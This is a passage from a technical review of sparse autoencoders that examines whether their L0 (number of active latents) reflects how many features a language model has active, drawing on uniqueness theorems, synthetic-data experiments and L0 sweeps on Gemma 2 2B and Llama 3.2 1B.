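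The sign now follows the correlation. In another case from *Feature Hedging*, the second feature was present in 10 percent of the inputs that contained the first and 20 percent of the others, or 17.5 percent overall. When the first feature is present, an offset of 0.175 leaves an average of $0.10 - 0.175 = -0.075$ missing, so the latent should contain a negative amount of the second feature, and the researchers found that it did.

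This explanation is inferred from the experiments and a short calculation, and neither paper proves a version of the theorem with offsets. The single-latent SAE also had too few latents in total, whereas Theorem F.2 is about too few active latents. Retraining the five-feature SAEs with the offset fixed at zero would directly test the explanation. If it is right, uncorrelated features should then blend positively.

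The formula also suggests that an offset protects BatchTopK better than TopK. Under BatchTopK with a large batch, whether latent $j$ is selected depends almost entirely on its own score, so the covariance is zero for independent features. Under TopK, latent $i$ takes one of the $k$ places whenever it is active, so latent $j$ is left out more often. This makes the covariance positive and should cause some blending even between independent features.

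The theorems also assume that features are orthogonal. If features overlap, the correct directions can leave some error even when enough latents are active, so a slope at those directions would combine the effects of a low $k$ and of the overlap.

### When L0 is too high

An SAE with too many active latents has the opposite problem, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well. Take two features at right angles that never occur together, so that each non-empty input has one active feature. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ could learn the directions $v_1 - c v_2$ and $v_2 - c v_1$ for any $c$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It would reconstruct the first feature as

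$$v_1 = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\,(v_1 - c v_2) + \frac{c}{1-c^2}\,(v_2 - c v_1),$$

and the second in the same way. Both coefficients are positive when $c$ is above zero, so the SAE has two active latents for one active feature. The reconstruction is perfect for every $c$, and the TopK loss gives training no reason to prefer the correct value, $c = 0$. With $k = 1$, only $c = 0$ has zero error.

A penalty on the latents' values would break the tie. If the directions have unit length, the two values for a feature of strength 1 sum to $\sqrt{1+c^2}/(1-c)$, which is smallest at $c = 0$ and more than twice as large at $c = 0.5$. This is consistent with Delisle and Tan's penalized TopK SAEs, whose most important latents reappeared far more reliably between training runs, though their data had a dominant direction that this example lacks.

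### When a sparse description is unique

Even if we knew all the feature directions, an activation could have two different descriptions, each with few active features, which would make its feature count ambiguous. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that this can't happen under certain conditions.

If two different descriptions, each with at most $k$ active features, add up to the same activation, their difference is a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel in this way. If $2k$ is less than the spark, no such pair of descriptions exists.

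Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it requires a search through sets of directions. A simpler condition, from Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In a set of $t$ directions that cancel, look at the one with the largest coefficient. Each of the other $t-1$ can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so $t$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. A description with $k$ active features is therefore unique, and the sparsest possible, if

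$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For $\mu = 0.1$ the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features. Most published L0s are far higher, but those SAEs' descriptions may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary of the theorem, that a sparse description is unique "only when" it meets the threshold, is therefore too strong.

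The bound is so low because it covers the worst case, and the closest pair of directions determines $\mu$ for the whole dictionary. If one pair out of millions has a cosine of 0.9, the limit drops to 1.06 and the guarantee covers only a single active feature, even on tokens where neither member of the pair is present. Spreading the directions out evenly helps only a little. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states the Welch bound, which gives a minimum coherence for any dictionary. For 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that minimum is about 0.036, so the guarantee can never cover more than 14 active features.

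Random directions allow far more active features than the bound suggests. Bruckstein and colleagues note that the spark of a random dictionary in $d$ dimensions is $d+1$ with probability one, so every description with up to $d/2$ active features is unique. In 768 dimensions, that is 384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite a result by Wu and Yu on a related question about learning a dictionary, in which the permitted number of active features grows with $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$. At $\mu = 0.1$, that is on the order of 100, up to an unspecified constant.

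But 384 is too high a limit for practical use, because it applies only to descriptions that match exactly. When an SAE leaves a third of the variance unexplained, an approximate match is enough, and far more descriptions match approximately than exactly. The limit for a real SAE depends on its error and on how its directions are arranged, and none of these results gives a usable number for it.

### When the directions are unknown

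An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the descriptions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when the data determine both. They assume that each sample has at most $k$ active features out of $m$, and that no two such descriptions give the same vector. With enough samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all of them with at most $k$ active latents is the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

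The guarantee therefore applies only among dictionaries with the same limit $k$. In the example with $v_1 - c v_2$, the correct dictionary is unique for $k = 1$, but infinitely many others also qualify if a second latent can be active.

"Enough samples" is also a demanding condition. Drawing $k+1$ random samples for every possible set of $k$ features is sufficient, which takes

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

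samples. With 32,768 features, this is about 1.6 billion for $k = 2$ and 23 trillion for $k = 3$, while researchers often train SAEs on 500 million tokens. Fewer samples may be enough, but the proof also relies on every combination of features appearing. In text many combinations never do, since "Canada" always comes with "country".

Recent work adapts such results to SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) drops the requirement that the number of features be known in advance, and allows more features than dimensions. It still assumes a cap on the number of features in each data point, and it identifies the minimal set of features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs uniquely recover the true features under extreme sparsity, where inputs almost never have more than one active feature. The token "Canada" has at least four, which is well outside that limit.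 *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that if two trained SAEs both reconstruct the data within a small error and meet some further conditions, their dictionaries and latent values must nearly agree with each other.

However, SAEs can agree with each other and still give the wrong count. In the example for Theorem F.1, every non-empty input lies along either $v_1$ or $v_1 + v_2$. Hillar and Sommer's result for $k = 1$ implies that these two directions are the only dictionary of two latents that can reconstruct the data perfectly with at most one active latent per input. Every two-latent SAE that does this would learn them and have an L0 of 0.8, although the inputs contain 1.2 features on average.

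## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The theorems show which way a low L0 pushes an SAE, but not what the SAE has learned when training ends. Researchers study this by training SAEs on synthetic activations and comparing every decoder direction with the true feature directions. Synthetic data is also the only setting where they can check L0 against the true number of active features, because nobody has a list of the features active in a real language model.

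In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso create each input by sampling which features are present and how strong each one is, then adding up the feature directions, scaled by those strengths. In their basic experiments, all the directions are at right angles, and each SAE has one latent per feature and trains on 15 million inputs. Most of the SAEs use BatchTopK.

### Five features

The smallest dataset is the five-feature one from earlier, with 20 dimensions and a true L0 of 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features.

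A second SAE had an L0 of 1.8, so with the correct directions it would have to leave out at least a tenth of the active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started it at those directions, but training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. When they changed the correlation to −0.4, the four latents gained a negative component of it instead.

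The blending increased with the strength of the correlation, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and did not occur at zero. It also increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little for the researchers to analyse the blending systematically. When they let the feature directions overlap slightly, as superposition requires, an L0 of 1.8 already distorted the latents too much, so they used 1.9 to show the same pattern.

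An error of 10 percent was enough to spoil four of the five latents, though it would be quite good for a count. In a language model, most pairs of concepts rarely occur together, so negative blending could be widespread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for "French poetry" that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Fifty features

The larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The probability that a feature is present falls in equal steps from 0.345 for the most common to 0.05 for the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although the stated probabilities add up to only about 9.9. They don't explain the difference, but 11 is probably the average in the data they generated.

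SAEs were trained at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE at 11 learned all 50 features. At 5, every latent blended correlated features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At 18, some latents were also blends, but many still matched single features. This fits the previous section's two-feature example, in which the correct dictionary and some incorrect ones had the same loss when the SAE had spare latents.

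When L0 has to be guessed, guessing too high is therefore safer than guessing too low, at least for learning correct latents. It is no better for estimating how many features are active, because an SAE with 18 active latents overstates that number by 64 percent even if most of its latents are correct.

### Ranking SAEs by reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE with the correct directions and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88. The SAE they had trained at that L0, whose latents were blended, had an error of 2.73, 44 percent lower.

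The measured error of 4.88 also helps check the disputed true L0, because it fits an average of 11 active features per input much better than 9.9. Feature strengths in this data average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and BatchTopK leaves out the weakest. If inputs have 11 active features on average, the correct SAE leaves out six of them, and its error should be about 4.8. If they have 9.9, it leaves out 4.9, and its error should be about 3.8.

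Papers that propose a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the design with the lowest curve as the best. On this data, the correct SAE has a higher error than the trained ones at every L0 below 11, so researchers using such a plot would reject it. Even at an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE's latents had almost no relation to the true features, its error was lower than the correct SAE's. Above an L0 of 11, the plot does little to distinguish the correct SAE from a degenerate one that uses extra latents, because both have errors close to zero.

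This undermines much of the published evidence. For example, the good reconstruction that Yao and colleagues report for AdaptiveK could mean that it finds better features or that it blends them more effectively. High reconstruction error is not a good sign in itself either, because a badly trained SAE also has it. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether L0 counts active features, since at an L0 of 5 the correct SAE and the blended one both have five active latents for 11 features.

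### Starting too high or too low

Two SAEs can finish training with the correct L0 and still learn different latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data, changing L0 linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then holding it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

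They attribute this to the blended latents sitting in a local minimum. Training at a low L0 pushes latents into blends that small changes can't undo later, and there is no similar pressure when L0 is too high. The SAE that started at an L0 of 2 spent only a sixth of its training at the correct L0, so a longer final phase might have repaired more of its latents. Even so, an SAE with the correct L0 may still have incorrect latents, and lowering L0 gradually during training is safer than raising it.

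### JumpReLU and the gap between present and absent

BatchTopK SAEs can't discover the true L0, but JumpReLU SAEs could in principle, since the researcher sets only the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature data with a range of coefficients and found that L0 stayed close to 11 over much of that range. They credit a training method from Anthropic, in which the penalty is

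$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, |a_i|\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs about $\lambda$ whatever its value. The penalty is close to a count of active latents.

This success is probably due as much to the data as to the method. A feature is either absent, with a strength of zero, or present with a strength near 1, and few strengths lie in between. In the simplest case, the cut-off for a feature's strength is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With a coefficient of $\lambda = 0.5$, the cut-off is about 0.71, and fewer than 3 percent of the nonzero strengths in this data are below that, so any smaller coefficient gives almost the same count.

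In Bal's toy network, which had no such gap, L0 fell steeply as the L1 coefficient rose. The two experiments differ in other ways, including penalty type and feature overlap, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap. But a stable L0 in a JumpReLU SAE is evidence about a real model only if that model's features are also clearly on or off.

### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

So far each SAE has had a latent for every feature. A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than the model has features, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) shows that this alone makes latents blend correlated features, an effect the paper calls hedging.

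The previous section used two of the four versions of their experiment with two features and a single latent. The table shows all four, which differ only in when the second feature occurs. The first feature is present in 25 percent of inputs in every version, and the true L0s follow from the stated probabilities.

| When the second feature is present | True L0 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
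| 20% of inputs, independently of the first | 0.45 | the first feature |
| 20% of inputs with the first, never without it | 0.30 | the first feature plus some of the second |
| 20% of inputs with the first, 10% of the others | 0.375 | the same kind of blend with a weak L1 penalty, the first feature with a strong one |
| 10% of inputs with the first, 20% of the others | 0.425 | the first feature minus some of the second |

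In the second case, the latent's cosine similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. An input that contains the first feature also contains 0.2 of the second on average, so a latent that includes a little of the second feature fits such inputs better than one that represents only the first. The second feature was mixed about equally into the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption changes the two differently.

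A stronger penalty helped only in the third case. There, a latent that contains some of the second feature can also become active when that feature appears alone, which could raise the latent's frequency from 25 percent to as much as 32.5 percent of inputs. The penalty discourages this extra activity. In the second and fourth cases, blending doesn't make the latent active more often, so a larger penalty doesn't discourage it. L0 is also 0.25 in those cases whether the latent is pure or blended, so blending can't be detected from L0.

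With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. But if one feature never occurs without the other, adding a second latent leads to absorption instead. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption, and no width avoids both.

Chanin and colleagues also found that absorption and hedging can cancel. In a dataset with one parent feature and three children, a standard SAE had absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE whose first latent had to reconstruct the input alone had hedging. Weighting that first latent's loss by 0.25 produced a nearly perfect SAE. They could tell that 0.25 was a good weight because they knew the features. They also found that a single weight can't always balance the two errors.

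### How the best L0 depends on dictionary size

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, at L0s from 1 to 20. They reasoned that an SAE with too few latents should use them for the most common features, because this reduces the error most. The 25 most common features account for 7.6 of the 11 active features on an average input, so the best L0 should be 7.6.

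Consistent with this, the latents were closest to single features when L0 was near 7.6 and much more blended when it was well above or below. The average overlap between decoder directions, which rises when latents share blended features, was also lowest near this L0. Even the best of these SAEs mixed some of the 25 missing features into its latents, as expected from hedging.

If features are sorted from most to least common and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th, the best L0 for an SAE with $w$ latents is

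$$L_0^*(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{w} p_i .$$

The table applies this formula to the 50-feature data, with the stated probabilities scaled up to match the paper's total of 11. The researchers trained SAEs only at widths of 25 and 50, so the other two rows are predictions.

| Latents | Best L0 | Share of active features with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 25 | 7.6 | 69% |
| 40 | 10.1 | 92% |
| 50 | 11 | 100% |

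This is the most important of the small experiments for counting active features. The L0 at which an SAE on a real model has the cleanest latents estimates only the number of active features that the SAE has latents for. It would underestimate the total number of active features by an amount that depends on how common the missing features are. The best L0 for the same model would also change with dictionary size, and none of these values would necessarily equal the total.

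Researchers could train SAEs at several widths, find the best L0 for each, and see whether the values level off. The values in the table level off because the data contains only 50 features. This is harder in practice because absorption tends to get worse in wide SAEs.

The formula also assumes that all features are about equally strong. Learning a feature reduces the error in proportion to how often the feature is present times its squared strength, so a narrow SAE might learn a strong, rare feature instead of a weak, common one. The SAE's best L0 would then be lower than the formula gives.

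### SynthSAEBench

Fifty orthogonal features don't closely resemble the features of a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The features overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

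The dataset's 10,880 features also form a hierarchy, with 128 general features at the top, four children for each, and two further levels below those. A child can be present only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. There are also random correlations between features. A few features are very common, while the rarest have a probability of 0.0005.

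The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs on real models also have too few latents to represent every feature separately. The researchers trained five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five training runs at each setting. They treated each latent as a classifier for the feature whose direction it matches best. Recall is how often the latent is active when the feature is present, and precision is how often the feature is present when the latent is active.

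As L0 rose, recall went up and precision went down. No design was close to perfect at any L0, including 34. The best F1 score was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to do better.

Precision and recall also determine whether L0 is right. If a feature has probability $p$, and its latent has recall $r$ and precision $q$, the latent is active on a share $pr/q$ of inputs. Adding this up over all latents gives

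$$L_0 = \sum_j \frac{p_j r_j}{q_j}.$$

A latent contributes the right amount to L0 whenever its precision and recall are equal, even if both are low. Suppose a feature is present on 1,000 inputs, and a latent is active on 880 of them and on 120 others. The latent is active 1,000 times, so its contribution to L0 is correct, although it is wrong on 240 inputs. If recall rises to 0.95 and precision falls to 0.80, the latent is active about 1,190 times and L0 is too high. An SAE could therefore have an accurate L0 on this data even if its latents make many mistakes.

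Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider an L0 of 25 a good setting for most designs, and they used it in their follow-up experiments. It is well below the true L0 of 34, as expected for a narrow SAE. By the stated probabilities, at least six of the active features per input are among the 12,288 that have no latent, which leaves at most 28 for the SAE to find. The researchers don't make this argument, and 25 was a practical choice rather than a measured optimum, so the agreement is only rough.

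There may not be a single optimal L0. According to the 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Chanin found that decoder directions match the true features best at one L0, while the pattern of active latents matches best at another. The survey concludes that the best setting can depend on what one evaluates, even for fixed synthetic data. The pattern of active latents matters more for counting features, but *Sparse but Wrong* bases its case for a correct L0 mainly on decoder directions.

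### Which of the small-scale findings hold

The results support the criticism of reconstruction plots. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in the benchmark but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, so that features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs learned to exploit the overlap instead of finding the features, and their reconstruction improved while their latents got worse.

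Correlation had a weaker effect than in the five-feature data. With stronger correlations, most designs reconstructed the data better and their F1 scores fell slightly, as expected from blending, but the match between decoder directions and true features showed no consistent trend. The researchers suspect that overlap and hierarchy mask the effect. The poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 seem to come from dead latents rather than from blending.

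The researchers adjusted the penalty automatically during training until each JumpReLU SAE reached its target L0, so that they could compare designs at the same L0. The benchmark therefore does not show whether JumpReLU would settle near the right L0 without this adjustment.

SAEs trained at the true L0 can fail to recover the features even when the dictionary is the right size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in which the SAEs had the correct dictionary size (3,200 latents) and the correct L0 (20). BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features (7 to 9 percent, according to the abstract). A TopK SAE did far better, with near-perfect recovery in one version of the data.

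Heavy overlap between features may be part of the reason. If $k$ features of equal strength are active in $d$ dimensions and their directions are random, the typical interference on any one reading is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times that strength. This ratio is 0.45 in the *Sanity Checks* data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench, while the basic 50-feature data has no interference. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since the TopK SAE handled the same amount.

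L0 can also be far higher than the number of active features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features, some of which occur only together with others. None recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to its closest latent, and about ten times as many latents as features were active. These runs cover ten of the 165 combinations of settings in the planned experiment, so other settings may do better. They are still a reason not to treat L0 as a lower bound on the number of active features, even though the evidence on absorption might suggest that it is one.

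### What the data assumes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a best case, meaning that an SAE design that fails on it has little hope on a language model. That is a fair use of synthetic data, but an SAE whose L0 matches the true number of active features on this data may still be wrong about a language model, because the data has three properties that a language model may lack.

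Every synthetic feature is a single direction, so the data can't show how to count concepts that a language model represents as circles or other shapes. The papers on L0 and SynthSAEBench both acknowledge this limit.

Every synthetic feature is also either present or absent, because the program draws a yes or no before it draws a strength. One follow-up experiment used average strengths of 4 to 5, raised their standard deviation from 0.5 to 10, and set negative values to zero. At the highest setting, about a third of the features that count as present have a strength of exactly zero. No method could detect these features, but they still count towards the true L0. F1 scores fell for every design, partly because weak features are hard to tell from interference and presumably also because of the features with zero strength. A language model stores only strengths, so its true L0 depends on how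 strong a feature must be to count as present.

Finally, the list of features in synthetic data is finite and fairly short. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears about once in 2,000 inputs, while the name of a small town might appear once in millions of tokens. Rare features can still add up. A million features that each appear once in 100,000 tokens would add ten to the average number active per token, and the L0 of an SAE without latents for them would include none of those ten.

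## Sweeps of L0 on real language models

On a real language model, researchers can't compare latents with the true features, so they need other signs that an L0 is wrong. They usually train several SAEs on the same layer, changing only L0, and see which L0 gives the best result on some measure of quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran such sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their main measure uses only the SAE's decoder directions, so it requires no labelled examples.

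### Overlap between decoder directions

When a low L0 makes latents blend, a common feature can end up in many of them at once, which makes their decoder directions more alike. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or $c_{\text{dec}}$, measures this likeness as an average over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| ,$$

where $h$ is the dictionary size and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. The formula takes absolute values because latents can also contain negative amounts of a feature.

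Suppose latent $i$ should match feature $v_i$, but its direction also contains an amount $\gamma_i$ of another feature $g$:

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\; v_i + \gamma_i\, g .$$

If all the features are at right angles, the cosine between two such latents is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. The correct dictionary scores zero, and the score rises once two latents contain some of $g$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this in an appendix. In their synthetic data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0.

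Features in a language model overlap, so even a correct dictionary would have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ above zero. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same extra feature with $\gamma = 0.1$, the average would rise by only about a tenth. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it would rise more than fivefold, to 0.09. A sharp rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ therefore suggests heavy blending, but a flat curve doesn't rule out mild blending.

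The score also barely changes when each feature is mixed into only a few latents. Suppose each of 32,768 latents contains 0.3 of one other latent's feature, a different one for each latent. At most 32,768 pairs would have a raised cosine, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would increase by about 0.1 percent, even though every latent would mix two features. The proof excludes this case by assuming that $g$ is a frequent feature that correlates with many others.

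A correct dictionary might not have the lowest score either. A language model could represent "Canada" and "France" in similar directions because they are similar concepts, and an SAE that made the two directions less similar would then score lower than one that matched the model. Absorption also raises the score, since every latent that absorbs "starts with S" contains the same direction.

### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

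Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and did three training runs at each L0. They also tested the SAEs with sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks.

On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Both curves bent at an L0 of around 200, just above the L0 values where they rose sharply, and probing scores were also highest there.

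On the Gemma layer, $c_{\text{dec}}$ agrees with probing only if we use the bend in its curve instead of the minimum. The reasoning behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ implies a minimum at the correct L0, but not a bend, so this confirmation is weaker than the one on Llama.

A separate comparison of BatchTopK and JumpReLU used SAEs trained on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. If the minimum measured a property of the language model, it should fall at the same L0 for both designs, since the model and layer are the same. The gap of 25 to 50 percent may only reflect how flat the curves are near the minimum.

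The designs differed more at high L0, where JumpReLU's $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less than BatchTopK's and its probing scores fell much less. The probing classifiers could use 16 latents, and their scores ranged only from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across all the SAEs in this comparison.

The estimates for three layers in two models are all near 200. These layers may have a similar number of active features, but the SAEs also had the same dictionary size and the same source of training text, and either could influence where the bend falls. In the synthetic data, the best L0 rose with dictionary size, so the estimate of 200 applies at most to features that a dictionary of 32,768 latents can represent.

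### Too high and too low at once

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked more closely at four of the BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, with L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. They projected training activations onto every decoder direction and plotted how often each projection value occurred. If latents match single features, most projections should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any given token. If latents blend several features, unrelated tokens should have larger projections onto them, both positive and negative.

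At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were spread widely around zero. At 200 they were much more concentrated. At 750 the central peak was even narrower, but a large hump of projections appeared above 10. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner at 750 and others more blended, because this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

That would be unsurprising in a BatchTopK SAE, which applies the same cut-off to every latent. JumpReLU may do better at high L0 because it has a separate threshold for each latent. These thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose, which fits this explanation.

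Some of the hump may also come from the larger number of active latents at high L0, since active latents should project strongly onto the activation. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 2.3 percent are active on an average token at an L0 of 750, compared with 0.6 percent at an L0 of 200. Plotting active and inactive latents separately would show whether this explanation is right.

If the researchers are right, even the best L0 for a BatchTopK SAE is a compromise. On some tokens, the SAE would have no active latent for a feature that is present, or would activate a latent whose feature is absent.

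### From determining L0 to guiding its choice

In the first version of their paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a different score and made a stronger claim. They projected a batch of $b$ activations onto all $h$ decoder directions, sorted the resulting $b \times h$ values from largest to smallest, and took the value at position $n \times b$. This is roughly the $n$-th largest projection on a typical token. If $n$ is well above the number of active features, the latent at that position should be unrelated to the token, so its projection should be near zero, and a large value suggests blending.

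The sweep used SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 from 10 to 250 in steps of 10, then at wider intervals up to 2,500 to save compute. The score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, both for $n = 700$ and for $n = 10{,}000$. Probing scores peaked in the same range, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. This range is at the end of the closely spaced values, so the sweep shows less detail above it than below it. The method also requires $n$ to be well above a reasonable guess at the correct L0, so the researcher needs a rough idea of the answer before starting.

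The abstract of that version announced a method "to determine the correct L0 value" for an SAE. In the version published at ICML, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replace the score with $c_{\text{dec}}$ and claim only that it can help guide the choice. They warn that some curves have broad minima, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out clearly wrong L0s, especially low ones, than at finding a precise optimum. They also note that its correlation with probing is imperfect, particularly at high L0, and recommend using it alongside other evidence. They think it is most useful for SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

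An automatic tuning procedure changes L0 slightly every 100 training steps, estimates whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ is rising or falling, and adjusts L0 accordingly, with a small bias towards lower values. It worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed a lot of manual adjustment, partly because the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve is so flat near the presumed correct L0 that the procedure easily overshoots.

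In places, the ICML version still describes 200 to 250 as the correct L0 for layer 12 and uses this range to argue that most SAEs on Neuronpedia have too low an L0. The sweeps support that conclusion much better than they support the range itself.

### Measures that favour other values

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues tested how accurately the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs classify the first letters of tokens. Accuracy was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones. They rightly warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results. Gemma Scope has only a few sparsity levels for each layer and dictionary size, so the true optimum may be far from the best value available. First-letter classification is also an unusual test, because every word has a first letter and linear probes detect it easily. An L0 that suits such a strong, common feature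 may be too low for weaker ones.

Gao and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the measure, even for the same SAEs. Raising L0 improved their probing results but made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns. An explanation of a latent that is active more often has to cover more cases, including weak activations that may be interference. Someone who values short, accurate explanations would therefore choose a lower L0 than someone who wants latents that classify concepts well, but neither choice would show how many features the language model has active.

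Hedging degree, from *Feature Hedging*, checks for blending more directly than $c_{\text{dec}}$. To compute it, one adds new latents to a trained SAE, continues training, and measures how far the old latents shift along the new latents' decoder directions. An old latent that had blended in a feature should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. But a small dictionary also causes hedging, so even if hedging degree had a clear minimum at some L0, that L0 could depend on the dictionary size as much as on the number of active features.

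### Latents that survive a paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded. It usually should if the latent represents part of the text's meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, and averaged the results for each setting. The table covers what they call rare latents, which are active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations.

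| Setting | Share of rare latents that stay active |
|---|---|
| $k = 32$ | 64.5% |
| $k = 64$ | 59.1% |
| $k = 128$ | 49.7% |
| 3,072 latents | 57.5% |
| 6,144 latents | 58.9% |
| 12,288 latents | 57.0% |

Stability fell steadily as $k$ rose, although latents active on at least half of activations stayed much more stable than the rest. Dictionary size made almost no difference to stability. Reconstruction improved with $k$, and with 12,288 latents the squared error fell from 1.35 at $k = 32$ to 0.89 at $k = 128$.

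Huang and colleagues trace the losses to latents whose scores are barely high enough to be selected. In the SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, about 94 percent of the active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. In one example, a latent fell from 128th place to 155th, although the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content.

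This matters for using L0 to count features, because many of the latents that a higher $k$ adds can disappear when the text is paraphrased. A latent that disappears while the meaning stays the same was probably not tracking a feature of the meaning. However, some latents respond to particular words or grammar, and a paraphrase should turn those off. The study also averages the activations of all tokens in a text into one vector before applying the SAE, so it doesn't measure L0 on single tokens.

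The group of rare latents also changes with $k$. With 12,288 latents, the average latent is active on 0.26 percent of activations at $k = 32$ and 1.04 percent at $k = 128$, so many latents that are too rare for the group at $k = 32$ would join it at $k = 128$. This probably isn't the main cause of the decline, because enlarging the dictionary at a fixed $k$ changes the average frequency just as much and had little effect.

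The results also give some information about whether there is a natural cut-off. If most texts had about 64 active features, followed by a clear gap, the scores just above and just below the cut-off should differ clearly at $k = 64$. Huang and colleagues found that these two scores were less than 0.01 apart on 10 percent of examples at $k = 32$, 27 percent at $k = 64$ and 54 percent at $k = 128$, with no dip at $k = 64$. Three values of $k$ are too few to rule out a gap somewhere else, and these averages wouldn't show a gap that fell at a different rank for each text. Still, nothing here suggests that 32, 64 or 128 separates present features from absent ones.

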